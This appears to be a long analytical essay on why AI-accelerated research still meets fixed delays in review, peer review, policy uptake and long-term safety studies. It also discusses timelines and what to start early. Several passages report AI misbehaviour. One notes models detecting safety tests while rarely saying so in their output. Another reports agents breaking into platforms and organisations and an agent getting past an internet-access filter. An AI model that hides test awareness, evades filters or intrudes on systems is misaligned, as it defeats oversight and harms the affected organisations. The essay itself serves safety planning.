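Formal checking can also help people understand a proof. A team led by Johan Commelin used Lean to verify and simplify a difficult proof by Peter Scholze without fully understanding it, according to slides from Lean (2026). Scholze described Lean as an assistant for finding a way through the proof. Claude agents wrote a 13-million-line formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in eleven days, but Kevin Buzzard, who had a five-year grant to formalise the same theorem, said we learned nothing about mathematics from it, according to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*. Mathematicians had understood the original proof for decades, and Buzzard's project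 could still add a version that people could use and learn from.

People can misjudge the importance of an answer even when it is correct and they understand it. In October 2025, OpenAI researchers announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists the problems, pointed out that GPT-5 had found existing solutions (The Decoder, *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*). His site marked a problem as open if he did not know of a solution. Checking the proofs again would not have revealed the mistake, which was about whether the solutions were new.

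### What happened to review when code output doubled

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a mid-sized software company. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. A pull request is a proposed code change, which a colleague normally reviews before it is merged into the main program.

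A study followed 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026. By the end of that period, the average active developer was submitting 44 pull requests a month, up from 21 in early 2025.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Total pull requests (early 2025 = 100) | 100 | 310 |
| Number of reviewers (early 2025 = 100) | 100 | 150 |
| Share that a person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Share that an AI reviewed | about 19% | about 84% |
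| Share that drew a written comment from a human reviewer | about 39% | about 21% |

The load per reviewer doubled. People reviewed about 2.4 times as many changes as before, but the number that no person reviewed rose ninefold. If the company had started with 100 pull requests, that number would have risen from 11 to 99. The company thus used all three ways of dealing with the queue: its staff reviewed more code and commented less, they skipped some of it, and AI reviewed most of it.

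The share of code changes that developers later reversed did not rise, and fixes did not become noticeably more common after AI-written changes. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. But these measures cover a short period and miss incidents and code that is hard to maintain. Developers also learn what their colleagues have built by reviewing it, and those who approve a change without comment may have learned little about it.

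The results come from one company with an unusually strong commitment to AI, where developers chose when to start using the tools. They show how an organisation can keep up with more output, but not whether its staff will still understand their software in five years.

### Peer review

Peer review is under similar pressure. NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, reported 21,575 valid submissions in 2025, up from 9,467 in 2020. It had about 20,500 reviewers in 2025, so if every paper needs four reviews, each reviewer would write about four. AAAI, another large conference, reviewed about 24,000 papers for its 2026 meeting, up from about 13,000 the year before. Much of this growth comes from more people working on AI, so it doesn't show how many extra papers AI has written.

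Some conferences now require authors to review other people's papers, so the number of reviewers can grow with the number of authors. But if AI lets each author submit twice as many papers, each reviewer's load doubles.

In experimental sciences, checking a result takes more than reading the paper. AI can now predict millions of new crystal structures, but somebody has to make and test the materials. Tomašev and colleagues warn that AI-generated ideas will move the backlog to laboratory testing unless institutions find better ways to choose what to test.

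### How much can AI help people keep up?

People who expect AI to solve this problem can point to the Riemann proof, which a large community checked in a day although no person could have read it. Taylor now uses AI to verify his own papers in Lean and has published instructions for other mathematicians to do the same. If authors did this before submitting, reviewers could spend their time judging whether a result is interesting and what it means.

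The gains are smaller where people still have to judge the work themselves. *Intuition to Evidence* (2025) cites an experiment with more than 200 engineers in which an AI assistant cut the average time to review a pull request by 23%. If the checkers in the queue example saved the same share of time on each result, they could check 130 results a month instead of 100, but the backlog after a year would still be 10,440 results, compared with 10,800.

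At ICLR, another AI conference, researchers randomly selected more than 20,000 peer reviews in 2025 and sent the reviewers AI-generated suggestions for improving them. About 27% of the reviewers who received suggestions updated their reviews, which became longer and more informative. The suggestions did not reduce the number of reviews that people had to write.

Today's AI models are better than the ones in these experiments, so the gains may now be larger. A good AI tutor could explain a proof at the reader's level and answer questions for as long as necessary, but there is little direct evidence of how much this would help experts. In the Turkish mathematics experiment, the chatbot that gave hints largely avoided harming students' exam results but did not greatly improve them. The eight biomedical researchers in the earlier survey expected that, even with very powerful AI, scientists' ability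 to absorb new tools would limit the speed-up.

### Safety claims made by AI about AI

In *Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks*, Simon Lermen (2026) argues that human oversight will fall far behind if AI systems do AI research. Lermen imagines 10,000 AI agents that each produce about 1,000 tokens a second (a token is a short piece of text, often part of a word), or about a trillion tokens a day in total. A thousand people reading full-time would read about 100 million words a day, roughly one ten-thousandth as much.

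This overstates how much people would have to read, because managers don't follow every thought their staff have, and most tokens would be dead ends or routine calculations. But a summary would have to leave out nearly everything, and if an AI wrote it, readers would depend on that AI to mention anything that made the research or the AI itself look unsafe.

A proof checker avoids this problem because it applies fixed logical rules. *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*, in the Hindustan Times, contrasts this with the statistical judgements an AI reviewer makes. A proof checker can accept a valid proof even if nobody trusts the AI that wrote it, but no one has stated "this model will not deceive its users" in a formal way that a checker could use. Lermen points out that claims about greater ability are easier to test than claims about safety, because a model cannot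 easily fake a high score on a hard coding test, but an unsafe model might behave well whenever it recognises a safety test.

He cites Anthropic's tests of its Claude Mythos Preview model. Probes of the model's internal activity found signs that it had detected it was being tested in 29% of transcripts, although its written output mentioned this in only about 1%. Someone who read only that output would have missed nearly all of these cases. The example also supports developing better tools, since the probes found cases that even a careful reader would miss.

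More time for each check would not solve the problem if people lost interest in checking. Lermen expects people to double-check less after the first few results turn out well, as they have with other kinds of automation. At the software company, a growing share of human reviews were approvals without a written comment. This fits the pattern, though the reviewers may have been busier or the changes may have needed less discussion.

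If a decision to release a model depends on only 20 of the month's 1,000 results, people who can check 100 have time to examine all 20 closely. They can leave much of the rest to AI, but they need to choose the 20 themselves or have a reliable way to check the AI's choice. Otherwise an unsafe model could steer them away from the results that matter.

A company could plant errors in AI-written safety reports and measure, within a few weeks, how many its staff catch with and without AI summaries. Planted errors can also test outside evaluators. The results would be much weaker evidence of how well people could check the work of an AI that was trying to hide something.

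## How long do governments and companies take to act on a finding?

Suppose the chatbot study ends in January 2029, and statisticians confirm within a week that two years of daily conversation leave people lonelier. Nothing changes for users until somebody changes the product or the law. Changing either usually takes five steps, and AI can speed up some of them much more than others.

| Step | Work that AI can speed up | What else takes time |
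|---|---|---|
| The finding reaches someone with authority | Writing a briefing | Getting onto that person's agenda, or waiting for a successor |
| That person believes it | Answering questions, comparing other studies | Learning to trust the source |
| Decision-makers weigh it against other interests | Estimating costs and benefits | Consultation, bargaining and votes |
| Officials or managers write a rule or plan | Drafting, translating, checking for conflicts with other rules | Budget cycles and notice periods |
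| People carry it out | Changing software, preparing courses | Hiring, training, inspection and the consent of those affected |

Some of these delays are deliberate. AI can draft a company's reply to a consultation in a minute, but a consultation lasts weeks so that the people affected have time to notice the proposal and object.

### What American cities did with their own results

From 2015 to 2019, the Behavioural Insights Team, which applies psychology to public services, helped 30 US cities run 73 randomised trials. Most tested the wording of a letter or email, such as a request to pay an overdue fine. DellaVigna, Kim and Linos later contacted every department involved to find out what it had sent since its trial (*Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption*, 2023). The cities had adopted a tested version after 20 of the 73 trials, or 27%.

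Adopting the letters should have been easy, because city staff had helped design them, lawyers had cleared them before the trial, and the team had presented the results to city leaders. Years later, 14 of the 15 staff who described the results got them right.

Cities adopted 30% of the versions that had produced a statistically significant improvement and 25% of the others. There were too few trials, 33 in the first group and 40 in the second, to show that evidence makes no difference. A significant result could have made adoption anywhere from about 15 percentage points less likely to 26 points more likely.

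Whether the city already sent a similar letter mattered much more. Cities adopted the new wording in 14 of 21 trials that modified an existing letter, but in only 6 of 52 trials that introduced a new one. The gap was 55 percentage points, while the 118 researchers, officials and others who forecast the results had expected 11. The gap remained when DellaVigna and colleagues compared trials within the same city.

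The researchers attribute the difference in adoption mainly to organisational inertia. An existing letter already has staff, a budget and a mailing date, so someone only has to change the words. A new letter needs a new routine, and after most of those trials the cities stopped sending anything. The trials were not randomly assigned to use existing or new letters, so other differences between them may have contributed. The cities got about a third of the improvement they would have had from adopting everything that worked.

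The researchers also asked city employees which of seven changes would most help them adopt successful letters. Employees ranked a higher priority from their leaders first, and stronger evidence and simple reminders last. If the employees are right, an AI that produces better evidence would do little for these cities. An AI that could run the whole mailing might help more by making a new routine easier to set up, but a manager would still have to want the new routine.

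### What Brazilian mayors did with other people's results

A lack of information was part of the problem in Brazil. For *How Research Affects Policy* (2021), Hjort, Moreira and colleagues offered 764 municipal officials, mostly mayors, the results of studies on programmes for young children. In exchange, the officials gave up an average of about $36 worth of tickets in a lottery for a trip to the United States. Those who saw a result generally moved their own estimate towards it within minutes, although about a quarter did not change their estimate.

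The second experiment tested whether information also changes policy. It covered 1,818 municipalities whose mayors were attending a convention in 2016. The researchers invited 881 of the mayors, chosen at random, to a 45-minute session on tax reminder letters, which earlier trials had shown to work. About 38% of those invited came. After 15 to 24 months, 32% of the municipalities whose mayors had not been invited used such letters. Attending the session raised the chance that a municipality used them by 10 percentage points.

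A 10-point effect from a 45-minute session is large, but it means that only about 33 more of the 881 invited municipalities used the letters. If the mayors who attended would have used the letters as often as the uninvited group without the session, more than half of them still had no letters in place at the end. The session may also have worked by making mayors think about unpaid taxes, and Hjort and colleagues accept that a recommendation without evidence might have worked as well.

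The two studies are consistent if different obstacles delayed different governments. A good briefing helped in Brazil because many mayors had the authority to act but lacked the information. The American departments already had the information but lacked a routine for acting on it or pressure from senior officials. Both studies concern cheap letters that hardly anyone opposes, whereas a rule on companion chatbots would face organised opposition and would probably need a new routine as well.

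### Where the 17 years come from

In medicine, people often say that research takes 17 years to reach patients. *Does the “17-year gap” tell the right story about implementation science?* (Thomson, Zimmermann and Montesanti, 2025) looked at 135 recent articles that cite the original source of that figure and found that 77 repeated it.

That source is a paper from 2000, Balas and Boren's *Managing Clinical Knowledge for Health Care Improvement*. It adds together estimates from separate studies, each covering one stage between finishing the research and using it on patients. For the last stage, Balas and Boren made their own estimate from nine procedures, including flu vaccination and mammography. They divided the share of patients receiving each procedure by the number of years since a landmark trial had supported it. On average, use had grown by 3.2 percentage points a year, so:

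time to reach half of patients = 50 ÷ 3.2 = 15.6 years

By one estimate, evidence takes at least 6.3 years to reach reviews and textbooks, and doctors then take another 9.3 years to put it into practice.

This calculation assumes that nobody used the procedure before the landmark trial and that use then grew at a constant rate. Uptake also varied widely. Cholesterol screening reached 65% of patients in about 11 years, while drugs that dissolve blood clots after a heart attack had reached only 20% after about 18. By the same method, reaching half of patients takes 8.5 years for the screening and 45 for the drugs. The 15.6-year figure comes from averaging the nine growth rates, and averaging the nine times instead gives about 20 years.

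Morris, Wooding and Grant (2011), in *The answer is 17 years, what is the question*, point out that one of the studies added up to reach the total of 17 years gave a range of 6 to 13 years for its stage. Using the whole range makes the total 17 to 23 years. They found 23 papers on delays in health research, few of which measured the same thing. Three of the estimates came to 17 years, but for different parts of the process.

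Long delays still occur in medicine. *So what?* cites a newer study by Khan and colleagues, which found that five practices for preventing or detecting cancer took 13 to 21 years to go from publication to implementation, with an average of 15.

If Balas and Boren's figures for the two stages are right, an AI that made the first stage 100 times faster would cut it from 6.3 years to about three weeks. The whole process would still take 9.4 years, so it would be only 1.7 times faster. AI could shorten the second stage too. Balas and Boren cite a combined analysis of 33 studies in which prompting doctors increased preventive care by 13.1%. City employees ranked reminders among the least helpful of the seven changes, but a department with no mailing routine can't act on a reminder at once the way a doctor with a patient in the room can.

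Doctors can also adopt treatments too quickly. Morris and colleagues note that doctors widely used the drug lidocaine for 25 years to prevent complications after heart attacks, with no evidence that it worked.

### The timetable of the EU AI Act

The history of the European Union's AI Act gives dates for the later steps of government action, but it cannot show how long a government takes to respond to a finding, because no single finding led to the Act. Its strictest duties apply to "high-risk" systems, such as those used in employment, education, credit, policing and critical infrastructure.

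| Date | What happened or is due | Time since the proposal |
|---|---|---|
| April 2021 | The European Commission proposes the Act | |
| 1 August 2024 | The Act enters into force | 3 years 3 months |
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on some uses of AI apply | 3 years 9 months |
| 2 August 2025 | Rules for general-purpose AI models apply | 4 years 3 months |
| 2 August 2026 | Original date for duties on stand-alone high-risk systems | 5 years 3 months |
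| 2 December 2027 | New date for those duties | 6 years 7 months |
| 2 August 2028 | New date for high-risk AI built into products such as medical devices | 7 years 3 months |

The dates up to 2025 after the proposal come from CMS (2026), and those for high-risk systems from Leaseurope and The National Law Review.

Passing the law took about 39 months, and the duties on stand-alone systems will start 40 months after that. Even if AI had let legislators agree on the day the law was proposed, the present timetable would still have given companies more than three years to prepare. Much of that time is for people to set up inspections, write technical standards and change how they work. AI could help with all of this, especially the standards.

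One advantage of the long negotiation was that legislators still had time to add rules for general-purpose models when ChatGPT came out, 19 months after the proposal. A law passed within a year would have needed amending almost immediately.

The same institutions moved faster when a deadline was close. The Commission published its plan to postpone the high-risk duties on 19 November 2025, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The amendment entered into force on 27 July 2026, just over eight months later and six days before the duties had been due to apply. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) describes its aims as reducing the burden on companies and dealing with acknowledged problems in applying the Act. Eight months is quick for the EU, but the amendment was much narrower than the Act, and its main effect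 was to give companies more time.

### Acting within days or weeks

Companies can act much faster when they only have to stop something they control. Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI concluded on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible and moved to contain them, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). On 18 August it announced that it had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*.

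On 20 September an agent in another training run got past a filter on internet access and questioned an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run. By 25 September it said it would pause all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to incidents during the summer, when agents probed US government websites. If so, the response took weeks or months rather than days.

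Anthropic also took time to act after an incident. On 30 July it disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests, some as early as April. A month later, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), it said it had halted outside cybersecurity tests and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. If much of the delay was in noticing the breaches, automated monitoring could have shortened it.

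The companies could act quickly because a few executives had the authority, the companies ran the computers themselves, and they could reverse the decision later. The incidents had also happened in their own systems, so nobody had to persuade them that the problem was real. If loneliness rises slowly among users, executives may still have the authority to act, but the other advantages are missing. The rise doesn't happen on a particular day, and the remedy may be a permanent change to a popular product.

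Fast decisions tend to be crude. OpenAI's September pause covered evaluation as well as training, so it may have delayed safety tests. The August pause did not prevent the September incident. A pause gives a company time to find and fix a fault, but the fix can take much longer than the decision to pause.

Governments can also act quickly, as they did when they authorised the first COVID-19 vaccines within a year. *From COVID-19 research to vaccine application* asks how a lag of 17 years could become one of 17 months, and notes that people can do extraordinary things in an extreme crisis. But Thomson and colleagues point out that the pandemic also led people to take up unproven cures such as ivermectin. Unlike ivermectin, the vaccines had been tested in large trials before the public received them.

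### What thirteen days were for

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, by MacAskill and Moorhouse, uses the 13-day Cuban missile crisis as its main example of a decision that needed time. They calculate that if history had run ten times faster, President Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet leader's ultimatum. Vasily Arkhipov, a Soviet naval officer, would have had less than an hour to talk his submarine's captain out of launching a nuclear torpedo.

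In the real crisis, many of Kennedy's advisers at first favoured an air strike on the missile sites. They argued for most of a week before he announced a naval blockade. Several changed their minds after they had time to imagine how the Soviet Union would respond, though no new fact had settled the matter. Robert Kennedy's belief that a faster decision would have been riskier is the judgement of one participant, but it fits these events.

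During the thirteen days of the Cuban missile crisis, leaders lost time because messages between Washington and Moscow took hours to send, decode and translate. The two governments set up a direct line the following year, which gave leaders more time to think. AI could also give them more time by translating messages, summarising intelligence and working out the consequences of each option. Working faster becomes dangerous when the other side also speeds up and expects an answer in 20 minutes.

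### Ways to speed up the steps

AI advisers could help with nearly all the thinking. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that an AI adviser could earn trust by making forecasts that people can check, and that people might then trust it on political or ethical questions with no agreed answer. Building that record takes time, because nobody can score a one-year forecast until the year is over. A good record on short-term forecasts is also weak evidence that the adviser would give good advice in a rare crisis. MacAskill and Moorhouse also worry that people may stop listening to AI, even when it is right, because they know it can argue persuasively for anything.

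Civil servants also need permission to use good AI systems, and MacAskill and Moorhouse recommend removing unnecessary obstacles now. Otherwise, companies could use AI to send thousands of pages of detailed comments to a consultation, and officials would have to read them all without AI. AI would speed up their reading and drafting, but judging by the American cities, a department can understand a result and still not act on it.

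Governments can save more time by agreeing in advance what they will do. Suppose a regulator waits for the chatbot study to end in January 2029, then spends a year on consultation and gives companies another year's notice. The rule applies from January 2031. If the regulator holds the same year-long consultation during the follow-up and settles what it will do for each possible result, the rule can apply from January 2030. If companies also prepare during the study, it could apply within weeks of the result.

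Medical trials already use rules like this to decide when to stop early. They work best when the possible results are few and easy to measure. If the chatbot study found harm only among people who live alone, a trigger based on the average result might never go off. People can also change their minds when a trigger is about to take effect. The EU committed to the date of 2 August 2026 two years ahead, but less than five weeks before that date, legislators gave final approval to postponing it.

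Training decision-makers before a finding arrives would help them recognise what it means. The Brazilian session suggests that even 45 minutes can make a difference when the policy is simple. Understanding what a new AI system might do will take longer. Trained people also leave, and if a fifth of them change jobs each year, only about half remain after three years. In the American trials, cities adopted the result in 33% of cases where at least one staff member who had worked on the trial was still in the department, and in 19% of cases where none was, though this difference could be due to chance. Training therefore has to continue after every election and reorganisation, and should include permanent officials as well as ministers.

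### Letting the AI decide

A government or company could also let an AI system make the decision. The system could read the chatbot study, weigh the interests involved and issue a rule within a minute. The middle steps would be faster because people would no longer spend time understanding the case, objecting to it and sometimes changing their minds. The rule would still take months to carry out if companies had to redesign products or inspectors had to learn new work.

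Having a person approve each decision helps only if that person has time to think. An official who receives 480 recommendations in an eight-hour day has one minute for each. The official can sign them all, but in practice will accept whatever the AI recommends.

The loss matters less when a decision is narrow and easy to reverse. A company might let software halt a training run as soon as an agent reaches a forbidden website, because staff can restart the run the next day. People still use their judgement, but earlier, when they choose the rule.

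Delegating a decision to an AI is harder to justify when people disagree about what matters. A rule on companion chatbots must balance the loneliness of some users against the comfort and freedom of others. A legislature can learn from better evidence how large each effect is, but not how much weight each deserves. Voters can remove legislators who choose badly, and legislative debate gives the losing side a chance to be heard. If an AI settled the question in a minute, the people bound by the rule would not hear of it until it was made.

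## Which safety questions should start early, and which can wait?

A study can inform a decision only if the result arrives early enough for people to act on it. Counting back from the decision gives the latest start date, the last date on which the study can begin and still be useful:

latest start date = decision date − (fixed wait + compressible work ÷ acceleration factor + uptake)

Suppose a government will decide in 48 months whether children may use companion chatbots. The study it needs includes 12 months of work that AI can speed up. It also includes 27 months of fixed waiting, with 3 for ethics approval and 24 for participants to use the product. Officials then need 9 months to act on the results.

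| Acceleration factor | Length including uptake | Latest start |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no AI) | 48 months | Month 0 |
| 2 | 42 months | Month 6 |
| 10 | 37.2 months | About month 11 |
| Unlimited | 36 months | Month 12 |

Without AI, the study has to start today. With AI, the researchers can delay the start by a year at most, and a tenfold speedup already gives them nearly all of that year. If officials agree in advance how they will respond, and so take six months instead of nine to act on the results, the study can start another three months later, which is more than any AI speedup beyond tenfold could add.

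The same calculation gives the longest follow-up that still fits before the decision, which is 34.8 months at a factor of 10. A study of five-year medical training would have had to start 25 months ago, so researchers who want to inform the decision would have to test the trainees partway through.

Starting on the latest possible date is risky because recruitment may overrun and the decision may come sooner than expected. If the decision is equally likely to come at any time between months 36 and 60, a study that starts in month 11 has a 50% chance of being ready in time, compared with 95% for one that starts today.

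Researchers also gain little by delaying a study until AI improves, because much of the work that AI can speed up comes after the follow-up. Suppose the 12 months of such work consist of 4 months of design and 8 of analysis and writing. A team that starts today might do the design 2 times faster with AI, and the analysis and writing 10 times faster two years later, for a total of 2.8 months. Waiting for the better AI before starting would cut the total to 1.2 months, saving 1.6 months of work, but it would delay the whole follow-up.

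### Four conditions for starting early

The case for starting early is strong when four conditions hold together:

- The answer could change a decision. Researchers can ask officials to write down what they would do after each possible result. If they would do the same thing every time, they don't need the study.
- Most of the delay is fixed. A project with 36 months of reading and coding and one month of waiting takes 37 months today, but 4.6 months at a factor of 10. It can wait.
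- No validated shortcut exists. If somebody has already checked an early measure against long-term results, a short study later may be enough. An unchecked measure doesn't count, because checking it takes a long study.
- The data will still matter when they arrive. A finding about one chatbot's settings may be out of date within a year, but a finding about teenagers who confide in AI for years probably won't be.

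Baselines are a partial exception. Researchers often can't name the decision a baseline will serve, so they can't properly check the first condition. But a cheap measurement may still be worth taking if nobody can take it later.

### Ten cases

The verdicts in this table are judgements based on the four conditions. Most depend on how fast people and institutions can act, and the evidence on that is patchy.

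| Question or task | Verdict | Main reason | What later AI can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-run effects of AI companions on children | Start now | The children have to grow older before late effects appear | Analyse interviews and conversations |
| Skill loss, and skills never learned | Start now | People learn and forget over years | Score stored samples of work |
| Baselines | Start first | Nobody can take them later | Score old answers in new ways |
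| Uplift trials | Prepare now, then repeat for each generation of models | Results age quickly, but advance approval and recruitment save months | Design tasks and analyse results |
| Verification trials between countries | Start now | Inspectors and officials need joint practice | Search for ways to cheat |
| Secure facilities | Start now | Construction and staff vetting take time | Design buildings and simulate attacks |
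| Training of decision-makers | Start now and repeat | People learn slowly and change jobs | Tutor each person |
| Literature reviews | Wait, unless a study starting now needs one | Nearly all the work is reading and writing | Most of the review |
| Data analysis | Wait, apart from quality checks | Stored data will still be there | Nearly all of it |
| Software tools | Wait, unless data collection depends on them | AI is making engineering cheaper | Most of the coding |

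Studies of children can start now without exposing a large group at once. Casper and Mindermann recommend that trials of mental-health effects begin small and widen cautiously, as drug trials do. The added stages take time, which is another reason to begin soon.

Researchers can still collect baselines in some places. Casper and Mindermann cite an estimate that 6.8 billion people do not use generative AI. A team could measure pupils in a region where few people use it, then return as it spreads. The results might not apply to countries where children already grow up with chatbots, but the team would at least have a measurement from before the change.

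Uplift trials are probably the clearest case for preparing a study early but running it later. The laboratory work can't begin years in advance because it needs a model to test. But a team that already has ethics approval, a tested set of tasks and a list of volunteers could begin within days of getting access to a new model.

Secure facilities include guarded buildings and computer systems for outside evaluators. In the ideal system Casper and Mindermann describe, evaluators cannot copy the model and the company cannot see which tests they run. The report says such infrastructure is known to be possible, but somebody has to build it and decide how much access each kind of test needs. AI could do much of the engineering while companies and evaluators are still negotiating.

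The same report lists hardware that would let a company or country prove it is keeping a commitment without revealing its secrets. Engineers could leave part of the design to later AI, but the joint exercises between countries need to start early.

Training decision-makers meets the four conditions less clearly, because it does not produce a single result. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* recommends training civil servants now so that they are already familiar with AI advice when it matters. MacAskill and Moorhouse also suggest that governments agree on a trigger in advance, such as the point at which AI does half the labour of machine learning researchers. They worry that, without one, a series of modest advances might never convince everybody that something serious is happening.

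### Start the clock and leave the analysis

Researchers do not have to choose between running a complete study now and doing nothing. They can start the part that takes calendar time and postpone most of the rest:

1. Recruit participants and get their consent for later measurements and new kinds of analysis.
2. Take the first measurements, and record which AI products each person uses.
3. Store the original essays, recordings and answers as well as the scores.
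4. Agree with companies on access to usage data and model versions.
5. Repeat the measurements on schedule, and leave most of the analysis until AI can do it well.

Somebody has to check the first few dozen responses immediately. If the questionnaire fails to record how often children see their friends, no later AI can recover the answers. Somebody also has to watch for participants in distress as responses come in, rather than wait for the final analysis.

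Getting consent is harder than storing the data. An ethics committee may refuse to approve analysis that nobody can yet describe, and parents may reasonably object to a company or university holding their child's conversations for ten years. A team could ask for permission again before each new use, keep names separate from answers, and let an independent body control access. These precautions cost money, and some participants drop out because of them.

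Researchers can also lose access to companies. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), outside evaluators still depend on company policy for access, although rules on independent audits are slowly developing. A research team that needs ten years of usage data should get a written commitment from the company before it enrols anyone.

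*Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research*, an online essay, makes a related argument for doing theoretical alignment research that people have no hope of completing before powerful AI arrives. Even a partial theory could help people direct later AI towards a useful problem. Without one, they would have to rely more on the AI's own judgement about what to study.

One reader of the essay replied that the time might do more good elsewhere, that a mistaken theory might mislead later AI, and that short timelines probably make such research about ten times less useful. The factor of ten is a guess, but the worry about mistaken theories is fair. Another reader applied the essay's argument to ageing research, which mostly collects data on slow processes. The argument seems stronger there, because later AI could replace a bad theory in days but could not do the same for ten years of measurements.

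*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* makes a similar case for gathering data and defining questions now, because this could let AI help with a particular problem sooner. When AI is improving very fast, getting that help even a few months earlier could matter a great deal.

### If the decision comes first

The most obvious objection to a slow study is that it may finish too late. In the example, a study that starts today is ready to use after about 37 months, and one that starts in two years is ready after about 61. The benefit of starting today therefore depends on when the decision falls:

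| Decision date | Study started today | Study started in two years |
|---|---|---|
| Before month 37 | Too late | Too late |
| Between months 37 and 61 | In time | Too late |
| After month 61 | In time | In time |

Starting now changes the final result only in the middle row. If the decision comes next year, neither study helps. If it comes in ten years, researchers can wait two years and probably do a better study.

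Two things bring more cases into that middle row. Researchers can report interim results, so a decision in month 24 could at least draw on a year of follow-up. Governments also often decide more than once. The EU moved the date for its duties on stand-alone high-risk AI systems by 16 months, and a country that sets rules on companion chatbots in 2028 may revise them in 2031. If a government makes a decision every two years, one will fall between months 37 and 61.

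Officials might treat interim results that show no visible harm after one year as evidence of safety. The researchers should therefore state in advance which effects the first year could and could not reveal.

### If the study asks the wrong question

A study that starts in 2027 may measure loneliness when the important effect turns out to be that teenagers stop learning how to settle arguments. This is a serious problem because researchers can add a question in the second year but cannot go back and ask it at the start.

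Researchers can make an early study more useful for later questions by measuring broadly and keeping the original material. A conversation between two teenagers, recorded to study loneliness, might also show how they handle disagreement. But longer questionnaires drive people away, and a study that measures too many things superficially may not answer any question well.

Faster research can help teams choose which questions to study. Casper and Mindermann cite an analysis of a Reddit forum about ChatGPT in which talk of attachment and emotional dependence rose sharply nearly six months before journalists at major outlets reported it. People who post on Reddit are not typical users, so the analysis can't establish how common dependence is, but it could give a research team reason to add questions on attachment to its next round.

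Sometimes it is better to wait before starting a long study. If nobody can say which kind of product people will use, how long they will use it or what might go wrong, a small pilot study is a better choice than ten years of follow-up.

### If the money would do more good elsewhere

Suppose a study costs $5 million, and having the result in time would improve a decision by an amount worth $50 million. Compared with doing nothing, funding it now is worthwhile if there is more than a 10% chance that the early start makes the difference. Funders have other options, however:

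chance needed = (cost × return on the best alternative) ÷ value if the early start matters

If another safety project would return $4 for every $1 spent, the chance has to exceed 40%. Nobody knows these returns well, but the formula shows why a funder can accept every point about fixed waits and still reject a particular study.

Researchers who can reduce the risk of AI taking over immediately may do most good by preparing for full automation of AI research by 2027, while funders may do more good by preparing for later dates. *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (January 2026), by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, compares the value of work aimed at automation by 2027, 2035 or 2045. Forethought expects a shortage of skilled people in the 2027 case, because funders could not usefully spend tens of billions of dollars before new projects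 had hired and trained their staff.

If Forethought is right, funding a ten-year panel need not take money from urgent work, but it might take an experienced safety researcher's time. Survey specialists and school researchers could run the panel, with a week of advice from the safety researcher. This would reduce the conflict but not remove it, because the panel would still need someone who understands what its results are for.

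### Short and long timelines

Forecasts of how soon AI will transform research changed quickly in 2026. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, uses two milestones. An automated coder is an AI so useful that a leading company would rather lay off its human programmers than stop using AI for coding. A superhuman AI researcher is an AI that a company would rather have working alone than a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI.

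In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported that Daniel Kokotajlo had moved his median date for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. The forecast timelines shortened slightly again in August, according to *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026). At that point Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress of the group, gave a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029.

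Three months later, after METR had estimated that progress at Anthropic was about twice as fast as before, the whole group expected that milestone in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slowed down. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) published the change quickly in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* and warned that the modelling might contain errors, though they thought these were very unlikely to affect the main conclusion.

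The results of a study that starts in January 2027 would be ready to use in early 2030. If the forecasters are right, the most important decisions about automated AI research will come long before then, so slow studies of people are a poor way to prepare for them. A rule on children's chatbots might still be under discussion in 2030, or the world might have changed so much that the study no longer matters to anyone.

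Others who follow the evidence are less sure of 2027. Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher that year somewhat below 50%. If there is no slowdown, he would be surprised, though not shocked, if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. Mother Jones notes that even most people who fear extreme risks from AI think those risks are more likely a few years away than a few months.

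Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the forecasts rely too much on tidy benchmark tasks. He cites data on real work inside OpenAI and Google, where AI handles much shorter tasks than the benchmarks suggest. At OpenAI, the length of task that AI completes 80% of the time grew much more slowly from June to October than the forecasts implied. He has little comparable data from Anthropic. The recent case for short timelines relies heavily on Anthropic's progress, much of it redacted, so the two sides are partly describing different companies.

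Planning a three-year study around a forecast that can move by a year in three months would be unwise. Mowshowitz thinks a plan is bad if it needs more time than 2027 allows or has no fallback if events take longer. A single slow study fails the first test. A funder could pass both by putting most of its effort into work that produces useful results within a year and some into slow studies that would be hard to start later.

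The slower scenarios deserve more weight than their probability alone suggests, if Forethought's estimates are right. Forethought roughly estimates that a future without AI takeover would be 30% to 50% more valuable if full automation comes by 2035 than if it comes by 2027. Cutting takeover risk by one percentage point in the 2035 case would then be worth as much as cutting it by 1.3 to 1.5 points in the 2027 case.

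Together, the forecasts support starting first on data that cannot be collected later, especially baselines, and on projects with useful interim results. They weaken the case for an expensive study that produces no results until 2032.

### Slowing AI development to gain calendar time

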